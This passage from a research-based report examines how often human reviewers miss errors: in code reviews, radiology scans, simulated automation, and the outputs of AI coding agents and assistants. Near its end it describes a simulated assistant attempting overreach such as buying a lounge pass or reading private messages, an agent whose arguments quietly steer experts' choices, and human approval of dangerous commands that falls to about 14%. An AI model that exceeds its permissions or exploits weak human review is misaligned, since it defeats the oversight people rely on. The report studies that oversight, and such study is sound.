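| Large, with complex logic | 233 | 10 | 3.5 (35%) | 26.9 minutes |
| Large, with much moved code | 490 | 9 | 3.16 (35%) | 23.9 minutes |

The large changes had about 8 and 16 times as many lines as the small one, but people spent only about three times as long on them.

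Some of the drop could come from harder defects, so Baum and colleagues also compared defects of a single type, in which the code passes two values to a function in the wrong order. The small change contained one such defect, and one of the large changes contained two. In each group of 25 reviewers, 19 found the defect in the small change, but only 8 to 10 found each defect in the large change.

The small change always came first, so people may have been more tired when they reached the large ones. But those who saw this large change last found the swapped values about as often as those who saw it second, so tiredness is unlikely to be the main reason.

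The experiment probably understates how badly people review long changes. Ninety-two people submitted the small review, but only 50 finished all three reviews, and those who gave up were presumably less patient than those who stayed. An impatient employee can't drop out so easily, but she can approve a long change without reading all of it.

One experiment gives no reason to expect that people will find more errors when the same output is split into shorter parts. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2019) gave 28 developers and students a change of about 100 lines, either whole or as two separate pull requests. Those who got it whole found an average of 1.42 of the three planted defects, and those who got it in two parts found 1.21, which was not a significant difference. Both groups took 13 to 14 minutes. Splitting reduced false alarms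 from six to one. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect on detection.

### The Cisco data

Programmers often hear that they should review no more than 200 to 400 lines of code at a time. One source of this advice is AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*. In it, Smart Bear, which sells review software, describes how Cisco used its product. Over ten months ending in May 2006, 50 developers carried out 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines. They reported far fewer defects per thousand lines when a review covered more than 200 lines, which Smart Bear took to mean that they reviewed less well. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) reports similar guidance from Google, which describes 100 lines as usually reasonable and 1,000 as usually too large.

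The Cisco data can't show that people missed a larger share of defects in large changes, because nobody knew how many defects there were. Suppose reviewers report 10 defects in a 1,000-line change, or 10 per thousand lines. That rate is the same whether the change contained 50 defects, of which they caught 20%, or 12, of which they caught 83%.

Large changes may well contain fewer defects per line, because they often include code that someone has moved, renamed or generated automatically. The average Cisco review covered 1,280 lines, and it seems unlikely that people wrote all of that code by hand. Very small changes can also produce very high rates, since one defect found in a ten-line change counts as 100 per thousand lines, which reviewers of a large change could hardly match.

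Smart Bear did consider this kind of problem for another finding. When programmers added explanatory notes to their code before the review, reviewers reported very few defects. Either the programmers had found their own mistakes while writing the notes, or the notes had made the reviewers less critical. The company examined 300 of these reviews and concluded that the first explanation was right. The article describes no similar check on the effect of size.

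### A formula for search time

During the Second World War, researchers working for the US Navy developed a theory of how best to search the ocean for submarines. Their leader, Morse (1974), in *Search Theory*, later applied the same mathematics to someone looking for a book on a set of shelves. It also gives a simple model of a reviewer looking for an error:

p = 1 − exp(−kt/L)

Here p is the chance that the reviewer finds a given error, t is the time she spends and L is the length of the output. The constant k is higher if she works quickly or the error is easy to recognise.

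1. Suppose she looks at one spot after another at random, and each glance has a small chance, g, of catching the error. If the output is twice as long, g is half as large.
2. The chance that she still hasn't found the error after n glances is (1 − g)ⁿ. When g is small, this is very close to exp(−ng).
3. The number of glances grows in proportion to t, and g shrinks in proportion to L. So ng equals kt/L, and the chance of finding the error is 1 − exp(−kt/L).

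Suppose a reviewer finds 70% of the errors in 200 lines of code in 10 minutes. Then exp(−10k/200) is 0.30, so k is about 24 lines per minute. If she spends the same 10 minutes on 1,000 lines, kt/L is 0.24 and she finds about 21% of the errors. She would need 50 minutes to find 70%.

| Length | Share of errors found in 10 minutes | Time needed to find 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 200 lines | 70% | 10 minutes |
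| 400 lines | 45% | 20 minutes |
| 1,000 lines | 21% | 50 minutes |
| 2,000 lines | 11% | 100 minutes |

In this model, a longer output doesn't lower the share of errors found if the reviewer's time grows with its length. The number of items she must review in a day therefore matters too, because it limits her time for each.

The experiment by Baum and colleagues provides a rough check of the formula. People found 59% of the defects in the small change in 8.5 minutes, which makes k about 3.2 lines per minute. With that k and the time people spent on the larger changes, the formula predicts that they would find 31% of the defects in the 233-line change and 15% in the 490-line change. They found 35% in both. The first prediction is close, but that may be luck because the defects were different. The second is far too low, perhaps because moved code needs little reading. A line count overstates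 how much a reviewer has to read if they can safely skip many of the lines.

It is less clear how much extra time people spend reviewing long outputs at work. *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* (2022) describes earlier studies with conflicting results on whether larger code changes take longer to get through review. Those times include waiting, so they are a poor measure of reading time.

### Where the formula fails

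The formula assumes that the reviewer looks at random and forgets where she has already looked. Morse compares this with a perfectly orderly search, in which the searcher covers every spot once and recognises the target whenever it comes into view. By the time an orderly search is certain to have found the target, a random one has a 63% chance of having found it. *Survey of Visual Search Performance Models* (Kee, 2017) describes a model in between, in which people try to search in order but don't fully remember where they have looked.

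Reading in order is worse than random search if the reviewer runs out of time. Suppose she reads 20 lines a minute from the top and catches 70% of the errors in the lines she reads. After 10 minutes she has read 200 of the 1,000 lines, so she has caught 14% of all the errors, and none in the last 800 lines. The reviewers in the file-order experiment did look at the last file, though they gave it less time than the first.

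A reviewer can also look straight at an error and not recognise it, whereas the formula implies that she will find any error if she looks for long enough. When the discount file came first, 22 of 56 people missed its defect, although the first file was on screen for more than eight minutes on average. More time might have helped some of them, but probably not all.

#### Errors that span distant passages

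Some errors are visible only to someone who connects two parts of an output, because each part looks fine by itself. For example, an insurance reviewer might read on page 2 of a report that a policy covers flood damage, and on page 18 that the company should reject a flood claim because the policy doesn't cover it.

If a reviewer has to notice two passages to find an error, and her chance of noticing each one is p, her chance of noticing both is roughly p². That is 49% when p is 70%, and less than 5% when p is 21%. She also has to remember the first passage when she reaches the second. In the experiment by Baum and colleagues, people with better short-term memory tended to find more defects of this kind (a correlation of 0.24), but memory made almost no difference to other defects. The swapped values were a defect of this kind because a reviewer had to compare the line that used the function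 with the lines that defined it.

A study that uses short outputs may overstate detection rates most for contradictions and other errors that reviewers find by comparing passages far apart in a long output. In a one-paragraph answer, a reviewer can see both contradictory statements at once.

#### Skimming, tests and summaries

People don't always try to read all of a long output. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers described their oversight as spot-checking rather than full review. This could make detection better or worse than the formula predicts. A developer who knows which parts are risky can find many of the serious errors in a few minutes, but one who just reads faster will miss subtle errors even in the lines she looks at, which means a lower k.

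Automated tests can make the length of code almost irrelevant. If a test fails and points to the faulty line, a programmer can find the error about as quickly in 2,000 lines as in 200. But tests don't help with errors that nobody thought to test for, and people miss defects in code written by AI agents even when they can run it.

A summary shortens the reading, but it may not contain the error. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of how users check an AI agent that carries out tasks on the web. In the first, the agent displayed a long record of its steps, with summaries placed among them. Participants found the record wordy and missed small but important errors. In one food order, a participant believed the record that the agent had added three items to the basket, but the basket held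 only two.

The researchers then designed a display that listed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. People found errors faster with it, but their final judgments were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. A shorter display can save time without raising the detection rate, so a study of AI review should measure accuracy as well as speed.

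### One given error or any error?

A longer output usually contains more errors. In *Lost in Stories* (2026), a study of long stories written by language models, the number of contradictions grew roughly in proportion to story length. So a reviewer of a long output may miss most of the errors and still be quite likely to notice at least one.

Researchers who study factory and aircraft inspection have faced the same issue. Kee explains that researchers traditionally measured the share of faulty items that inspectors noticed, while later models used the share of all defects found. The two measures are equal when each faulty item has one defect, but they can differ greatly when an item has several.

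Suppose there is one error in every 100 lines, and the reviewer from the earlier example again has 10 minutes.

| | 200 lines | 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Errors present | 2 | 10 |
| Chance of finding a given error | 70% | 21% |
| Chance of finding at least one | 91% | 91% |
| Average number of errors missed | 0.6 | 7.9 |

The two 91% figures match because the output's length cancels out. If d is the number of errors per line, the output contains dL errors, and the reviewer misses each one with probability exp(−kt/L). If she finds or misses each error independently of the others, the chance that she misses all of them is exp(−kt/L) raised to the power dL, which equals exp(−ktd).

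A study that measured only whether reviewers rejected a faulty output could therefore show no effect of length, even though the share of errors they caught had dropped from 70% to 21%. Real reviewers won't fit the model exactly, because finding one error can change how they look for the next. In experiments that Kee describes, people found their second and third targets faster than they would have by searching at random. A reviewer who only has to approve or reject may also stop at the first error.

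How much the missed errors matter depends on what the insurance reviewer does when she finds one. If she rejects the 20-page summary and a colleague checks the whole claim again, she may need to notice only one error. If she corrects the errors she found and approves the rest, the errors she missed remain in the summary.

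## What do heavy workload and a long run of correct output do to checking?

A reviewer can check a long output as thoroughly as a short one if she takes enough time. At the insurance office, her other work often leaves too little time, and after months of good drafts she may feel she doesn't need to check so thoroughly. Neither of these much affects a volunteer who spends half an hour with an unfamiliar AI system.

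Psychologists use the term "automation complacency" for reduced checking of an automated system that has usually been right. Checking a reliable system less is sometimes sensible, although the term implies a fault.

### Complacency in a flight simulator

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. In the study, 40 people flew a simulated aircraft on a PC for four half-hour sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some, and the participants had to catch those themselves.

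For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than those whose routine varied in reliability.

The rarity of failures can't easily explain this difference. The changing routine spent half its time at each level, so it failed about as often as the two constant routines did on average. Perhaps the changes reminded people to keep watching the routine.

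When people only had to watch the systems, they caught failures very well, whether or not the routine's reliability changed. Competition for attention probably explains why complacency appeared only when they had other tasks. An aircraft drifts off course if nobody steers it, so steering draws attention away from gauges that usually look the same as they did a moment ago. Suppose each malfunction stays visible for 10 seconds. Someone who glances at the gauges every 5 seconds will see every malfunction, but if she starts to trust the routine and glances only every 20 seconds, she will see half of them. Someone with no other task has little reason to look away. A study in which people only review AI output resembles the version of the experiment with no other tasks, so it could miss complacency that would appear at work.

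The automation in that simulator failed repeatedly, but in a 1996 follow-up, Molloy and Parasuraman had it fail only once per session. People doing several tasks were less likely to notice the failure if it came late in the session than if it came early. This design more closely resembles working with an AI system that hardly ever fails. But each session yields only one hit or miss, so researchers need many participants to estimate a detection rate.

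*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of this research, concludes that experts become complacent too, that simple practice doesn't stop this, and that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias. If that is right, the EU's requirement that overseers stay aware of this bias may do little to reduce it.

### Heavy load without misplaced trust

People also miss more when they have too much to watch, even if they have no reason to trust the automation. Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) describes an experiment in which 60 licensed drivers spent 40 minutes in a simulated self-driving car. They had to spot cars stopped dangerously at intersections, with the front end sticking out into the drivers' lane. The researchers told them the automation couldn't detect these cars. Even in the first ten minutes,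 drivers caught at best about 88% of them, and their accuracy fell by between 7% and 21% over the drive.

Workload explains the drivers' misses more convincingly than complacency, which Pat DeLucia, one of the researchers, suggests may set in when a car drives itself. These drivers knew that the automation would never spot a dangerously stopped car, so they had no reason to rely on it for that. Drivers who passed a stopped car every two seconds caught a smaller share of the dangerous ones than drivers who passed one every four seconds. Drivers also did worse when they couldn't predict which side of the road the next car would be on. Each car was visible for only about a third of a second, so the task was more like watching a fast AI agent than reading a claim draft.

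A fast pace may do more harm when errors are rare. Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues (2016), in *Cyber Vigilance*, had 24 people act as network defenders for 40 minutes. A display showed columns of internet addresses and port numbers, and participants pressed a key when a new entry matched one already in its column. The researchers varied how often the display changed and how often a change brought a match.

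| Pace | Matches found when 20% of updates had one | Matches found when 5% of updates had one |
|---|---|---|
| 8 updates a minute | 89% | 89% |
| 16 updates a minute | 77% | 56% |

Doubling the pace while matches were common lowered detection by 12 percentage points, and making matches rare at the slow pace lowered it by less than one point. Both changes together lowered it by 33 points, whereas a researcher who had studied pace and rarity separately would have expected a drop of about 12.

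Each condition had only six people, so some of that extra loss may be due to chance, and the interaction between the two factors narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). But if the factors do reinforce each other, adding up their separately measured effects would underestimate how much a study overstates how many errors people catch at work.

People don't always rely more on automation the longer they work. In another simulation, 131 students supervised four unmanned aircraft for two hours while dealing with messages, warning lights and other small tasks. In one of the main tasks, software marked suspected enemy tanks in a photograph and recommended whether to authorise a strike. It was right 60% of the time for one group and 87% for the other.

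The researchers expected tired students to accept more recommendations to save effort. Instead, the students accepted fewer strike recommendations as time went on, especially when the software was less reliable. Their acceptance rate was higher than the software's accuracy at first and lower by the end.

The students with the less reliable software judged the tanks about equally well for 45 minutes, did worse for an hour, and recovered in the last 15 minutes. The researchers suspect the students tried harder at the end because they could see on the map that the aircraft were nearing the end of their routes. A half-hour test would have missed the decline. The recovery may not happen in an office where reviewers face another full queue the next day. Even the better software was wrong in about one of every eight recommendations, so this experiment can't show what a long run of correct output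 does.

### Reading scans at twice the speed

A reviewer with too many items can keep up by spending less time on each. In a small experiment, five radiologists each read 12 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at their normal speed and 12 others of similar difficulty at twice that speed. They made 6 major misses in 60 scans at normal speed and 16 in 60 at double speed, and four of the five did worse at the faster speed.

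The formula for random search predicts a similar increase. It gives the chance of missing something as exp(−kt/L), so halving the time, t, turns a miss rate of m into √m. If every scan contained one important finding, the radiologists missed 10% of findings at normal speed, and the formula predicts √0.10, or 32%, at double speed, which is 32 misses per 100 scans. If only half the scans contained one, they missed 20% at normal speed, and the formula predicts 45% at double speed, which is 22 misses per 100 scans. The actual figure was 27 per 100, between these two predictions.

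Five radiologists is a very small sample. According to Radiology Business's *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?*, Muroff and Berlin found that many articles on reading speed also tested few radiologists on a limited number of scans.

Records of ordinary work don't show that errors are associated with faster reading. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* describes a comparison in which radiologists had spent an average of 25.8 minutes on 27 CT scans with errors in their reports and 25.0 minutes on CT scans without them. For 30 X-rays, the averages were 1.2 and 1.0 minutes. In a larger American study, described in AuntMinnie's *Neuroradiology exam reading errors slow workflow, boost shift volume*, errors were associated with longer reading times (odds ratio 1.18).

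Difficult scans probably take longer and also lead to more errors, so these results don't mean that radiologists can safely hurry. The insurance reviewer might spend 5 minutes on a simple claim and miss almost nothing, then spend 20 minutes on a disputed one and overlook a mistake. Her records would link slow reading with errors, even though she would miss more if she rushed the disputed claims. The doubled-speed experiment was small, but it is better evidence of what haste does because the researchers decided which scans each radiologist read quickly, which largely avoids this problem.

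### Busy shifts

*Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate* (Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues, 2024) has the best large data set on daily volume. It examines 643 errors that specialists in brain and spine imaging made at an American academic hospital between 2014 and 2020, and compares error rates on quiet and busy shifts.

| Scans read in the shift | Recorded errors per 1,000 scans |
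|---|---|
| 19 or fewer | 1.34 |
| 20 to 28 | 1.88 |
| 29 or more | 2.60 |

When Ivanovic and colleagues divided the shifts more finely, they found the highest rate, 3.03, on shifts with 67 to 90 scans. This is 2.26 times the rate on the quietest shifts, or 126% higher, though they report it as 226% higher. The rate dropped to 2.07 on shifts with 91 or more scans, and they attribute this drop to the small number of such shifts.

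These aren't detection rates, because nobody knows how many abnormalities there were to find. The hospital learned of errors by rechecking a small random sample of scans and reviewing reports that someone had later amended, so most errors probably went undiscovered. Suppose that abnormalities were equally common on quiet and busy shifts, that the recorded errors were all misses, and that the hospital was equally likely to discover a miss on either kind of shift. The miss rate would then also be 2.26 times as high on the busier shifts. A radiologist who catches 95% of abnormalities on a quiet shift would catch 89% on a busy one, and a radiologist who catches 80% would catch 55%.

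The true effect of volume could be smaller or larger. The researchers tried many ways of dividing the shifts and kept those that separated the groups most clearly, which tends to exaggerate differences. They also didn't account for shift length. But they think busy shifts may have included more simple scans, which would hide some of the harm.

*Effect of shift schedule and volume on interpretive accuracy* (2018) covers 2,922,377 examinations from a company whose radiologists read images remotely. The average shift had 68 examinations, but the average shift with a major error had 119. A radiologist who reads more examinations has more chances to make a mistake, even if the risk per examination never changes, so this difference is not strong evidence that heavy workloads cause errors.

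Suppose half of all shifts have 20 examinations and half have 180, and radiologists make errors at the same low rate on both. The average shift has 100 examinations. But nine in ten errors happen on the busy shifts, so the average shift with an error has about 164. In general, if every examination carries the same small risk:

average volume of shifts with an error ≈ mean + variance/mean

In the real data, the mean was 67.6 and the standard deviation was 60.24. The formula gives 67.6 + 60.24²/67.6, or about 121, slightly more than the actual 119, so this comparison provides no evidence that the radiologists made more errors per examination on busy shifts. They may also have coped better than hospital staff would, since Health Imaging notes that remote radiologists generally work in quieter surroundings.

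Ivanovic and colleagues avoided the problem by dividing the number of errors by the number of scans. Wildman-Tobriner and colleagues also found an effect of volume among trainee radiologists, whose odds of a miss were nearly three times as high on busier shifts, according to Radiology Business. Heavy volume probably raises the miss rate, but these records are a poor basis for estimating by how much.

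### Paying someone to check a reliable system

Even reviewers with plenty of time need a reason to check carefully. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises an argument by the business professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon that motivating people to check costs more as AI errors become rarer. A simple model shows how this can happen.

Suppose an insurance firm can't see how carefully its reviewer reads. It pays her w for each draft she approves or corrects, unless an error gets out. Reading a draft properly takes time and effort that she values at c. A share p of the drafts contain errors, and she catches a share d of those errors when she reads properly.

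1. If she approves a draft without reading it, she keeps her pay with probability 1 − p.
2. If she reads it, she keeps her pay with probability 1 − p(1 − d), but bears the cost c.
3. Reading therefore raises her chance of keeping her pay by pd. It is worth her while only if w × pd is at least c, so the firm must pay her at least c/(pd).

Suppose that reading a draft costs her $1, that she catches 75% of errors, and that each missed error costs the firm $500.

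| Share of drafts that are faulty | Pay needed per draft | Losses avoided per draft by reading |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $6.67 | $75.00 |
| 2% | $66.67 | $7.50 |
| 0.2% | $666.67 | $0.75 |

When 2% of drafts are faulty, a dollar's worth of reading prevents $7.50 of losses. But under this contract the firm would have to pay almost $67 per draft to get the reviewer to read, because the reviewer so rarely loses money by not reading. A rational firm would give up on the checks. Bastani and Cachon call this a contracting paradox. Managers may respond by delaying the use of better AI, accepting occasional failures, or even choosing a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

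The size of the problem in this model depends on the contract. If the firm paid the reviewer $66.67 for each error she caught, and she earned this on 1.5% of drafts by reading properly, the firm would pay an average of only $1 per draft. But she might go weeks without a bonus, and she would have a reason to flag anything doubtful, which someone would then have to verify.

The argument is also based on incentives, not on measurements of what reviewers do. The radiologists who unknowingly read planted mammograms still found 70% of the cancers even though cancer was rare, so people evidently keep checking for reasons other than pay.

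Wharton adds that oversight costs less when people can tell where an AI system is likely to fail. Suppose 2 of 100 drafts are faulty and both are among the 10 that concern flood damage. The reviewer can concentrate on those 10, where one draft in five is faulty, which makes it much cheaper for the firm to motivate her.

### When is it right to check less?

From the firm's point of view, reading a draft is worthwhile if the expected saving exceeds the cost:

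p × d × cost of a missed error > c

With the same figures, the firm should have her read every draft if more than about 0.27% of them are faulty. Skipping drafts is therefore a mistake if 2% are faulty, but if only 0.2% are, reading them all costs more than it saves. If a missed error costs $50,000 instead of $500, the threshold falls to about 0.003%, and she should keep reading even if the system is extremely reliable.

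By this standard, researchers can't call reduced checking a mistake just because people miss more failures. They also need to know what people gained by attending to something else. In the flight simulator, whether reduced checking was a mistake depends on how much a missed malfunction mattered compared with poor steering or fuel management.

The reviewer's interests may differ from the firm's. If she expects a missed error to cost her only $20 worth of trouble, reading the drafts isn't worth her time when fewer than about 7% of them are faulty. At 2% she would rationally stop reading, although the firm and its customers would be worse off.

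She also doesn't know the true error rate. If she reads n drafts, her chance of finding no errors is (1 − pd)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate reasonably compatible with a perfect record.

| Drafts read without finding an error | Highest plausible share of faulty drafts |
|---|---|
| 12 | 29% |
| 100 | 3.9% |
| 1,500 | 0.27% |

She would therefore need to read about 1,500 drafts without finding an error before she could be fairly sure that the rate was below the firm's threshold. This also assumes that she keeps catching 75% of the errors. As she begins to skim, she finds fewer errors, and the system seems more reliable than it is. If she approves drafts without reading them, a clean record is no evidence that the system is reliable. The record may also no longer apply after an update to the AI system.

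Reading fewer drafts can greatly reduce the detection rate. If a reviewer reads a random 40% of drafts and catches 75% of the errors in those, she catches 30% of all errors. A study that had her read every draft would overstate her detection rate at work by 45 percentage points. If she instead chooses the riskiest 40%, and they contain 80% of the errors, she catches 60% of all errors at the same 75% rate, and the overstatement is only 15 points.

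### What a short study of a new system can't reproduce

A researcher can create some of these pressures in half an hour by giving participants a second task, setting a fast pace or limiting the time for each item.

A researcher can't give study participants months of experience with the AI system, and frequent errors keep runs of correct output short. If 20% of drafts are faulty, people see an average of four correct drafts between one error and the next. At 2%, they see 49, and at 0.2%, they see 499. A session of a dozen drafts can't show how someone reads after 499 correct ones. It also can't show whether that person would start reading carefully again if an update made the system worse, or how months of performance targets and little feedback would affect their effort.

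People may bring habits from other AI systems into a study. Someone who uses a chatbot every day might trust a new system from the first item, as the students with the simulated aircraft seemed to do. That person could then catch fewer errors than an experienced reviewer who has learned which claims the system gets wrong. Researchers who test only people new to a system can't tell whether months of use have made an office's reviewers careless or taught them where errors are likely.

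## How often do people catch the mistakes of current AI systems?

In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested how well people review the output of current AI systems: commands proposed by a coding agent, code it has written, errands proposed by a personal assistant, and draft replies to patients. Average detection rates ranged from 14% to 76%, all in simulations or test environments. AI companies and hospitals have also published figures from ordinary use, but these measure what people approved or used, not how many errors they caught.

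### One dangerous command in a coding session

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, can run commands on a user's computer. Until August 2026, it asked for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic then made "auto mode" the default on most of its plans. In auto mode, a separate AI classifier checks actions and blocks those that look dangerous, so users see far fewer permission prompts.

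Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that the company used to help justify the change. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no harm because only the text of the prompt had changed.

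The testers blocked the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6% (95% confidence interval: 11.6% to 15.8%). They blocked about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

Anyone with the right knowledge should usually recognise a clearly dangerous command when they read it, so most testers probably approved it without reading it properly. If a tester recognises 90% of such commands when she reads them and none when she doesn't, a detection rate of 13.6% means she reads about 15% of her prompts. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers blocked harmless commands, so their discriminability and criterion are unknown.

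Anthropic also ran the same commands through auto mode, which blocked 937 (89%) of them.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added almost nothing as a second check. They blocked 6 (5%) of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so the two checks together would have stopped 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone. The testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 if their misses had been unrelated to the classifier's. The commands the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

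### Did the testers become less attentive?

Fatigue or growing trust could explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but so could existing differences between the groups of testers. Each tester encountered only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people.

Suppose careful testers block 25% of dangerous commands and hasty testers block 5%, regardless of when in a session the commands appear. If 60% of the testers who see a dangerous command early are careful, the early group blocks 17%. Hasty testers approve prompts faster, so they get through more of them. If only hasty testers reach 50 prompts before seeing the dangerous command, the late group blocks 5%. The detection rate is then 12 percentage points lower in the late group, although no tester's attention has changed.

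This is an extreme case, and the real decline may be a mix of both kinds. Anthropic doesn't explain how the vendor chose when the dangerous command would appear. Even choosing at random wouldn't fully solve the problem, because only long sessions can contain a command after 50 prompts. The vendor could have avoided this by giving everyone the same number of prompts and placing the command at a random position among them.

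### Nothing of their own to lose

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, because it sells Claude Code and a low detection rate for people makes auto mode look better. An outside vendor recorded the count, so this interest is no reason to doubt it. But the rate depends on choices such as which commands to use and how many routine prompts to show before them, and the article gives few details about these.

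The article calls the participants "professional testers", but a chart caption quoted by Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, calls them "paid developers", so it isn't entirely clear who they were. A tester who doesn't write code might read a dangerous command carefully and still not recognise the danger. Willison finds it believable that auto mode is safer than constant approval prompts, but he wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about how well it resists deliberate attacks.

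The test environment could have made the testers less careful than ordinary users. A command that deletes everything is much less frightening on a machine that exists only for a study than on a laptop that holds a year's work. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners, surveyed 115, and found that how closely they check an agent depends on the importance of the task, the consequences of the action, time pressure and trust. By that account, the low stakes of the test gave the testers little reason to check.

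Other differences work in the opposite direction. The testers knew they were being evaluated, and each encountered a dangerous command within a single session, whereas a programmer at work might not encounter one for weeks. So 13.6% could be too low or too high for ordinary use.

Anthropic itself doesn't apply the figure everywhere, since it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* likewise described auto mode as arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully approves every action. Recommending human review makes sense only if people check much more carefully when the stakes are high than the testers did.

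### The same job as a game

The detection rate was far higher in a browser game where players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure, knowing that some are threats. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* analyses about 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 plays. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player caught 66% of them.

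In catching threats, players also blocked many safe commands. They caught every threat in 35% of plays, but in just 21% of plays they did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Between 43% and 59% of players blocked each of three harmless commands that the game's developer singles out, while 7% approved everything.

The rate in the game is 53 percentage points higher than in Anthropic's study, but the warning may not be the reason, because the two also differed in almost every other respect.

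| | Anthropic's study | Browser game |
|---|---|---|
| What people knew | Someone was evaluating them | Some commands were threats |
| Threats | One per session | About 34% of commands |
| Commands per person | More than 50 in some sessions | About 10 per play |
| Other work | A coding task | None |
| Time pressure | None reported | A running clock |
| Feedback | None before the one threat | A score, and a pause after each mistake |
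| Kind of threat | Clearly dangerous | 37 threats, some obvious and some not |
| People | Recruited and paid | Volunteers who found the game online |
| Stakes | None of their own files | A score |
| Measure | One decision per person | Average over several threats |

Most of these differences helped the players, but time pressure and the less obvious threats made their task harder. Players caught 88% of the obviously destructive commands, which are probably the closest match to those in Anthropic's study, so the gap on similar commands may have been more than 70 percentage points.

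Rarity alone probably can't explain that, since the volunteers who searched for tools did only 23 points worse when the tools were rare. The warning, the lack of other work and the feedback presumably mattered too, but nobody can say how much each contributed without changing them one at a time, with the same commands and the same kind of people.

Within each play of the game, players improved over the first few commands, then missed slightly more towards the end. The developer suggests two explanations, fatigue and a last-minute rush for points, but the data can't separate them.

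### Code that passes its tests

A programmer who uses an agent also has to judge the finished code, which takes longer than judging a command. Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 programmers each use a coding agent to write six short Python functions. The agent's code was correct for two of the functions and failed the automatic checks for another two. For the remaining two, it had a "silent" defect, meaning it passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

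Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result, or 39%. They noticed another four but didn't manage to fix them, so they detected about 45% in all.

In 65 of the 71 cases where participants missed the defect, they did more than run the required checks. But in 23 cases they ran only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work, which were unlikely to expose the defect. In 35 cases they produced evidence that could have exposed it, and in five of those they didn't recognize what the evidence meant.

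In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), the reviewers rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were nearly as confident about the defects they missed as about those they fixed, so an employer can't find out how well reviewers are doing by asking them how sure they are.

Halfway through, participants saw how their first three functions had done in a fuller test. They fixed 10 of 36 silent defects (28%) before this feedback and 18 of 35 (51%) after it. Each set of functions came first for some people and second for others, so easier tasks don't explain the rise. Practice may explain part of it, but one participant reported suspecting a trap after the first round and checking more thoroughly in the second.

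If that suspicion caused most of the improvement, the difference between the two rounds roughly measures the effect of learning that good-looking output may hide a fault. A researcher who tells participants this at the start would get a result of roughly 51%, while an employer whose staff haven't learned it would get roughly 28%.

A visible failure may also make people more attentive, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after code that had failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 when one correct function came in between. Those 11 cases involved only six people, however, and overall, participants fixed silent defects about as often at any point after a visible failure (40%) as before one (39%).

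Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The fix rate varied even more between defects, from 8% in one function to 75% in another. Had the study used other functions, the same people could easily have averaged 20% or 60%.

### Experts who follow the agent's lead

People may not notice how much an agent influences them even when they do the checking themselves. In a trial that Anthropic published in October 2026 (*Who's Aligned to Whom?*), Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference (working out from data what causes what) to analyse a data set with a coding agent and recommend a policy. Four decisions about method each had two defensible options and, unknown to the specialists, a coin flip determined which one the agent favoured.

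Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, when 50% would mean that the agent had no influence. We would expect this result if they followed the agent on 72% of the decisions and ignored it on the other 28%, matching its preference by chance on half of those. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

This isn't a detection rate, because neither option was an error. If one had been, an agent would have found it harder to make a good case for it, and the specialists might have resisted more often. Still, someone who reviews an analysis made this way starts with reasons supplied by the system she is supposed to check.

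### Three ways to ask for permission

Most people who will use AI assistants aren't programmers. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant for one day of emails, travel and errands. The user's tasks required 11 of the 18 actions the assistant attempted. The other 7 were overreach, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

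One group, who approved or denied every action themselves, blocked 59.6% of the overreach and allowed 94.1% of the required actions, which gives a d′ of about 1.8. For another group, an AI model allowed eight harmless actions by itself and left the other ten, including all the overreach, for the user to decide. This group blocked 53.9% of the overreach.

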